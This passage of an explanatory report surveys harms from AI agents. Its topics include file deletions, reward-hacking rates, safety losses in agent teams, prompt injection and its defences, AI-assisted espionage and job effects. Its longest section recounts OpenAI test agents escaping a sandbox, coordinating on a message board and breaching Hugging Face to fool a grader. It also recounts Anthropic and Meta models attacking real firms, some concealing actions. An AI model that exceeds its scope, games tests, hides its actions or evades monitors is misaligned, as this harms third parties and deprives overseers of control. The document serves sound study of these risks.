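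PocketOS also complicates the argument that agents repair their own errors, because the deletion was itself an attempted repair. An agent that keeps trying after an error will finish more tasks than one that gives up, but it will also sometimes bypass an obstacle that should have stopped it. To avoid this, the agent has to identify which of its actions are irreversible, and in this case it apparently did not.

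*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in. At that speed, the outcome depends on which files the agent can reach and whether copies of them survive. Another agent, with access to a television production server, reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before release. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

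### Bad work, wrong goals and failures between agents

A refund agent that reads $18 as $81 is unreliable. It has the right goal but pursues it badly, and a more accurate model would make this error less often.

Suppose instead that the shop tells its agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent closes them unanswered. It may do this with perfect accuracy, but it is pursuing the wrong objective, and a more capable agent could be better at finding such shortcuts. Researchers use the term reward hacking, or cheating, for when an agent exploits a flaw in how somebody measures success.

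Agents that work together can also cause losses even when each does its own job properly. One agent might approve refunds while another sends the payments, with each leaving the check for duplicates to the other. Improving either agent's accuracy would not prevent duplicate refunds, because neither has the job of checking for them.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or misunderstood its task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, or interfered with a task's set-up, to get impossibly high scores. METR rejected the explanation that the models had misunderstood the task because, when asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them.

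The researcher Kunvar Thaman found that the model wrote out a rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If so, clearer instructions should help. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that quotes Thaman, reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning. Better instructions take little effort and are worth trying, but a deployer should not rely on them alone.

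Real incidents often mix these failures. The PocketOS agent seems to have made a factual error about the volume, but it also went well beyond its task by using a token it had come across. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 complaints that users posted online, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, classes 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, though a report can have several labels. About 79% of the incidents did negligible or recoverable damage, while 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm.

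Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model assigned the labels. People also have more reason to post about a deleted folder than about a small mistake, so severe harm may be rarer among all failures than among those reported here. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a narrower set of 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly exceeded its scope and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. This proportion is worrying for anyone who supervises agents by reading the agents' own reports, but it can't be generalized to all agents because METR chose cases of deliberate misconduct.

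### How often agents cheat

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Four models with openly downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

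One scenario resembles the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

Each scenario variant ran only five times, so the scores are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes small differences near the top of the ranking unreliable. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from the small number of runs. Newer models also did better in some families, with lower scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

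Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A cheating rate in these scenarios is not the rate a shop should expect in its own work, where most tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. A rough estimate needs another number:

expected cheating runs = tasks × share offering a shortcut × cheating rate

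If an agent handled 10,000 tasks a month and 5% of them offered a shortcut like those in the test, a model with a 0.8% cheating rate would produce four cheating runs a month, and one with a 62.8% rate would produce 314. The choice of model clearly matters, although the 5% is hypothetical and few deployers will know their own figure.

Agents may have more reason to cheat on longer tasks. According to URIBurner, METR's May risk report found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Some successes that developers and buyers see on hard tasks may therefore be false. Such counts also tend to miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for actions that fall outside a task's scope or break its rules, and it treats the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor can miss some of these actions.

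In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test, so it is not always clear whether an agent has made a mistake or carried out an attack.

### When several agents share the work

A firm can add more agents to catch one agent's errors, but they may catch fewer than independent reviewers would. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. More may get past two copies of the same model, because they can miss the same errors and each may check only its own part of the work.

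In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. Their main team had a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, it had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less.

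The researchers made it impossible to catch 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget covered treatment for only 14. Every program therefore had to give up some safety or some savings, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up.

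Teams of agents usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task to build a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm cannot tell from tests of a single agent how a team of the same agents will behave.

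The study traces much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Programmers in the team were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, so they discovered fewer of its dangers. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Deployers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but in the team this meant that nobody took responsibility for the patients' safety.

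On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. To test the explanation, the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The gap then fell to four points, which could be due to chance. This analysis alone cannot prove that the missing checks caused the gap, because something else might have affected both. But giving one agent responsibility for safety increased testing and repair and also raised the safety score, which strengthens the case.

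That agent, the safety lead, was one of the eight programmers. It was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead raised the safety score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks. Even with both measures, the recommender team using Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points below the single agent.

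Several more obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- Having agents review one another's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems.
- Opening a group chat, which helped some models on the sepsis task.
- Making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Managers can learn the most from the last of these failures. On the sepsis task, making one of the eight programmers responsible for safety, with the power to carry out that job, usually closed the gap, but telling all eight that safety was their job did not.

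The study tested only Claude models, and the link between diffusion of responsibility and safety was much weaker for the recommender. The goals also conflicted, so a lower safety score meant a cheaper program. Calling the result a failure therefore assumes that the single agent struck the better balance. That assumption seems fair for sepsis, where a missed case was fatal according to the task description, but it would be harder to defend in ordinary business decisions about cost and quality.

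### Fewer incidents per use, but larger worst losses

Laboratory tests cannot show whether the world's losses from AI are rising or falling. Trout and colleagues approach that question by dividing an index of reported incidents by an index of use. They estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Growth of 350% means that use multiplied by 4.5, so over the two years

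incidents per unit of use = (2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20 of the 2023 level

This is a fall of about 80%. The number of incidents still quadrupled, because use grew about twentyfold.

The result depends on how fast use grew. If use had multiplied by 3.5 a year, the fall would have been 67%. The study also reports that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, more than quadrupling. If use had quadrupled in both years, the fall would have been 75%. All three estimates show a fall, but a firm should not treat the 80% as a precise measure of how much safer its own agents have become.

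Trout and colleagues call the data noisy. Each index combines several sources, and they recalculate the results without one source, then without two, to see how much the results depend on any single source. They also discuss biases in both indexes and whether the indexes measure the right things.

Both the incident count and the measure of use make the ratio uncertain. Firms often keep their mistakes private, and reporters may ignore an AI mistake that they would have covered two years earlier. But missing reports could explain the whole fall only if the chance of an incident being recorded had dropped by 80% in two years, and growing public interest in AI could just as easily have increased reporting. Agents also process far more text than chatbots to complete one piece of work, so if use means text processed or money spent, the ratio can fall even when the error rate per completed task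 stays the same. The estimate covers advanced AI in general, including chatbots, so it may not describe agents well.

However, the study concludes that the worst cases appear to be getting more severe. It contrasts a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022, the kind of error that led to a ruling against Air Canada, with wrongful death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is a handful of striking cases, and a lawsuit's claims are allegations until a court decides them. The study's lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in demand for AI insurance. But the conclusion is plausible, since firms now let AI systems do more consequential work.

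The worst loss on record would probably have grown even if individual incidents had become no more dangerous, because four times as many incidents give four times as many chances of an extreme loss. If, among large losses, one twice as big is half as likely, then having four times as many incidents also makes the largest loss to expect roughly four times as big.

Incidents per use can fall while the worst losses grow. The effect on expected loss depends on the average cost of an incident, which the estimate does not measure. If there were 80% fewer incidents per unit of use, the average incident would have to cost five times as much for the expected loss per use to stay the same. A single very large loss could raise the average that much. For example, 1,000 incidents that cost $1,000 each total $1 million, and one more that costs $4 million would raise the total to $5 million.

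The falling rate is therefore some reassurance to a shop whose agent handles small refunds under a spending limit. For a firm whose agent can delete its only copy of a customer database, the worst case matters more than the rate. Insurers also face the risk that one fault could cause losses at many firms at once, because three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

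## How agents are hijacked, misused or break into systems unprompted

Cyberattacks involve AI agents in three ways. An outsider can trick a firm's agent into misusing the access the firm gave it. A criminal or spy can use an agent to attack others. And in 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, without anyone telling them to. A firm can restrict its own agent, which limits what an outsider gains by tricking it. But it has only its ordinary computer security to protect it from a criminal's agent or one that has escaped from an AI company's test.

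### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent does what the attacker wants. For example, a thief might email a shop whose agent handles refunds, complain about a broken kettle, and add a line, invisible to staff, that tells the agent to pay the refund into a different account. The thief doesn't need to break into the shop's computers, because the agent reads the message as part of its job.

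The attack works because a language model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and everything its tools return as one stream of text. The scaffold marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the builder's words more weight than a stranger's email. But the marks are text too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email.

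Older software had a similar weakness, which let attackers run database commands by typing them into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models don't separate the two, so firms should plan to limit the damage and not count on a complete fix.

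The damage a deceived agent can do depends on its permissions. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns against building an agent that can read private data, read strangers' text and send information out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its users' email and files, could do all three. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers. Even without access to private data, an agent that reads strangers' text can be tricked into doing harm if it can make payments or delete files.

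Success rates depend heavily on how many times the attacker can try. Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave results from a prompt-injection test that Gray Swan had built. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the attacker got through in 33.6% of cases, and with 100 attempts in 63.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

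P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures are lower because some situations resist attack much better than others. They still mean that an attacker who could send 100 emails would usually have succeeded against one of the strongest models of the time.

Safeguards around the model make attacks less likely to succeed. When Anthropic began testing a web-browsing agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, the company reported a success rate of about 1% for its Opus 4.5 model with newer safeguards, on a different set of attacks, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

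Low attack success rates can also reflect weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether the attackers in its tests knew about the defence and had time to work around it.

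A different approach is to limit what injections can do when they succeed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent split into two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the plan. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. This system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That drop is moderate, but somebody has to write the rules, and untrusted text can still put false facts into the answer.

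The shop can easily apply the same idea by letting the refund tool pay only the card used to buy the kettle. The thief would then gain nothing from the hidden line, even if it completely fooled the model.

### Agents in the hands of spies and criminals

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators got past Claude's safety training by presenting the work as authorised security testing.

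Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If that is right, the main effect is to lower the attackers' labour costs, because a team that does only 10 to 20% of the work itself can run five to ten times as many operations.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Some told Ars Technica, in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025), that they could not get such results from the same models. They compared AI with older hacking toolkits, which saved attackers time without greatly extending what they could do. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders normally share after an attack, so outsiders could not check its claims. The company also had a commercial reason to present its model as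 powerful. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

The missing evidence is the most serious of these objections, because the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate and there is no standard way to measure it. The doubt about whether agents could do so much of an intrusion is weaker now, because eight months later agents carried out an entire break-in at Hugging Face with no human direction. That makes the estimate for 2025 more plausible but does not confirm it.

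*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an unsigned summary of a security company's findings, describes a later case in which a single operator used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Work on that scale had previously required a team. Gambit worked from materials it had recovered from the attacker, whereas Anthropic relied mainly on records of how the group used its model.

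AI also helps people find software flaws that attackers can exploit. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

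A steady share of 1.4% still means that attackers use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with about 700 a year earlier. If attackers had been unable to keep up with the new discoveries, the share would have fallen by half. Defenders find many of the new flaws, and software makers can repair a flaw once it is recorded, but repairs are slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

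### The test behind the Hugging Face break-in

During a test called ExploitGym in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test as 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on a test machine. It proves its success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. In the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May 2026, the best model solved 157 tasks.

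OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous cyber work. The agents ran in sandboxes, sealed computer environments with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they could still reach one shared internal service, which supplied software packages. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts), but they did not cover these tests, leaving the sandbox as the main safeguard.

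Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part with reduced safeguards. It accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), which summarises an outside investigation of the incident.

### Warning signs from May

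The behaviour began during ordinary training, two months before the break-in. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service. Other agents got further over the next eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
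|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in the shared service, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody intervened |
| Late May | Some exchanged notes and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 26 and 27 | Some took administrator control of the shared service | An alert led on-call staff to the ExploitGym run, and they advised that it need not stop |
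| July 4 and 5 | Their heavy activity knocked the service offline | Staff found the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| July 7 and 8 | After testing resumed, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect the activity until July 19 |

The alert of June 27 is the most troubling of these episodes. The monitoring tool worked, and the staff who investigated correctly linked the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed signs and failed to act on them, and this was a failure to act. Having a supervisor who can stop an agent provides little protection if there is no rule for when to stop it.

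The July repair had a similar weakness. Staff closed the route the agents had used and removed the access they had gained, and the rebuilding happened to erase the message board. But none of this changed how the agents responded to impossible tasks, and they found new routes within about a day of the restart.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 10, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used credentials like these and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with internal credentials and a limited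 amount of other data.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous system whose owner the company could not identify. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

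Investigators at Hugging Face used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Safety filters on the leading commercial models blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender's questions about an attack from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. It recommends that other firms have such a model ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safety filters.

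OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside the company's network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research machines. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to suspect its own models.

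On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. A week later, it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure. The incident also bears on whether insurance covers an attack that nobody ordered and on what companies tell their shareholders.

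### Why the agents attacked

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, and that many still went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the investigation found a stranger motive. Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of agents' reasoning and actions.

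The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent obtained its flag in the intended way. They expected this check to expose their shortcut. Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs, which might show how the scoring worked and how to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

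Impossible tasks did much to set it off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy, and the agents that worked longest were the most likely to find the board.

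Training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Gray Swan's cheating tests measure the same tendency in milder settings.

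The attack then spread through the message board from a few agents to about 700. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because the research seemed useful to all of them and they tended to help their "peers".

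One exchange between agents resembles prompt injection, although no outside attacker took part. An agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's system wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and went ahead, although the other had no authority to give it. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust such unauthorised instructions.

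Some agents wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and left the board. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another told it not to. But once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part.

METR and Redwood investigated independently and without payment, but the scope was narrow. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, and the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though the investigators reported that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. Their account of the agents' motives relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave things out.

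### What OpenAI changed

The August report's main security lesson is that more than one barrier should separate an agent from the outside world. OpenAI had kept its agents off the internet, but the shared service had internet access, so a flaw in that service undid the restriction. The company now isolates risky tests in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, and it is building tools to stop a whole category of tests at once.

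OpenAI has also written the rule that staff lacked in June. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because, in the retrospective reviews, the company had improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and a new kind of misconduct would be harder to catch.

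OpenAI reran ExploitGym on the same models with the instructions and software that surround them in commercial products. In preliminary tests, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that customers face much less risk than the July tests would imply. The results don't show how often a customer's own agents would compromise outside infrastructure, because that depends on how often they meet a task they cannot finish.

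OpenAI is also rewarding models during training for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Each time, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the test.

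- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
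- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because it believed the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on September 9, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised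 the attack.

Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models themselves. One is "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and the other is "recklessness". Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is still high for models that should refuse. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

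In the Mythos 5 case, a new monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was at risk. The approver in Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Reading an agent's reasoning helps when the agent openly describes what it is doing, as agents mostly did at OpenAI, but it can mislead a monitor when the agent has rationalized its actions.

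On August 6, Meta became the third major AI lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit to such an incident. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full account (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Irregular had run this test too. It told Reuters that the cause was the same set-up fault as in Anthropic's cases and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, The News reported.

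Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a test by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access on purpose and took a series of unauthorised actions. A faulty connection therefore cannot explain every case.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Fortune she was surprised by how long the three AI companies took to notice the intrusions. A deployer with a small technical staff is unlikely to do better by watching logs, since even firms that build the models and employ specialists to test them can miss an intrusion for days or months.

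### Cheating or loss of control

Experts disagree about whether OpenAI's agents went "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks they didn't. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, and it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the agents had no malicious goals but considers "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Both views appear in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

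Good evidence supports Woodward's reading. The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had asked them to attack software, removed the usual filters and set some tasks that may have had no solution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On this view, the remedy is mostly better engineering. Stephen Casper of Harvard and Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, both told Scientific American that OpenAI should have contained the test better, although Saxe called the testing itself normal practice.

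But Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, and the details that emerged later fit Hobbhahn's description better. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they wrote in their own notes that it was outside the task, so the attack can hardly be described as following instructions. Some agents stopped working on their assigned problem and tried to get credentials and access for the group.

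Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for an agent cannot direct or stop it, even if the agent has no malicious goals. OpenAI could stop its agents, and began shutting down the ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert of July 19. But for the 11 days before that alert, it did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and concludes that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

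All of the confirmed break-ins happened in security tests with safeguards removed. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything, but the deletion at PocketOS is a reason not to rule it out. That agent was a commercial product doing routine work, and when it met an obstacle, it too used a credential it had found, which nobody had given it for the task.

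## How agents replace paid work and what the job figures show

Agents can do harm even when they work as intended, because firms buy them to save labour and some people may lose their jobs. The number of jobs lost depends on how much of the work agents can take over and whether customers want more of that work once it is cheaper. Employment records so far show fewer young people entering some occupations but no widespread job losses. The records do not separate the effect of agents from that of AI as a whole.

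### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A clerk on a shop's support desk looks up orders, issues refunds, calms angry customers, trains new colleagues and reports damaged goods to the warehouse. Software that issues refunds takes over one of these tasks. The job disappears only if too little work remains to justify a wage, or if the shop can combine the remaining tasks of several jobs into fewer jobs.

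Automation can also create work. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive, which encourages firms to hire. Lower costs let firms cut prices, and customers may then buy more. Some tasks are new, such as checking what the agent did. The paper concludes that existing studies cannot determine the total effect, because the technology is recent and few firms use it heavily.

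An invented example shows how the channels combine. A support desk has 100 staff and buys an agent that resolves 60% of cases. The remaining cases take 1.5 times as long as the old average. The number of staff the desk needs is

staff = old staff × share of cases left × relative time per case × relative demand

If demand is unchanged, this gives 100 × 0.4 × 1.5 × 1 = 60. The remaining cases take longer on average because the agent handles the easy ones. If no individual case has become slower, the 60% of cases the agent resolves used to take only 40% of the clerks' time. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise a 60% resolution rate even though the shop would save only 40% of its labour.

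If the lower cost raises demand by 20%, the desk needs 72 people. The extra cases might come from longer opening hours, or from customers who used to give up before anyone answered. Demand would have to rise by 67% for the desk to keep all 100 staff.

Economists measure the response of demand to price by its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that the agent is free, that wages are the desk's only cost and that the price of support falls as far as its cost. With an elasticity of e, the desk then needs

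staff = 100 × 0.6^(1 − e)

If the agent is free, the desk keeps all 100 jobs at an elasticity of 1. The 20% rise in demand corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.36. A real agent costs money, so the price falls by less and demand has to respond more strongly to keep the same jobs. If the agent adds a tenth of the old cost to every case, the desk needs an elasticity of about 1.4 to keep its 100 staff. An elasticity that high is unlikely for customer support, which people rarely buy for its own sake. It is more plausible for software or video, where a lower price can bring in customers who previously bought nothing.

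### Delegating work and assisting workers

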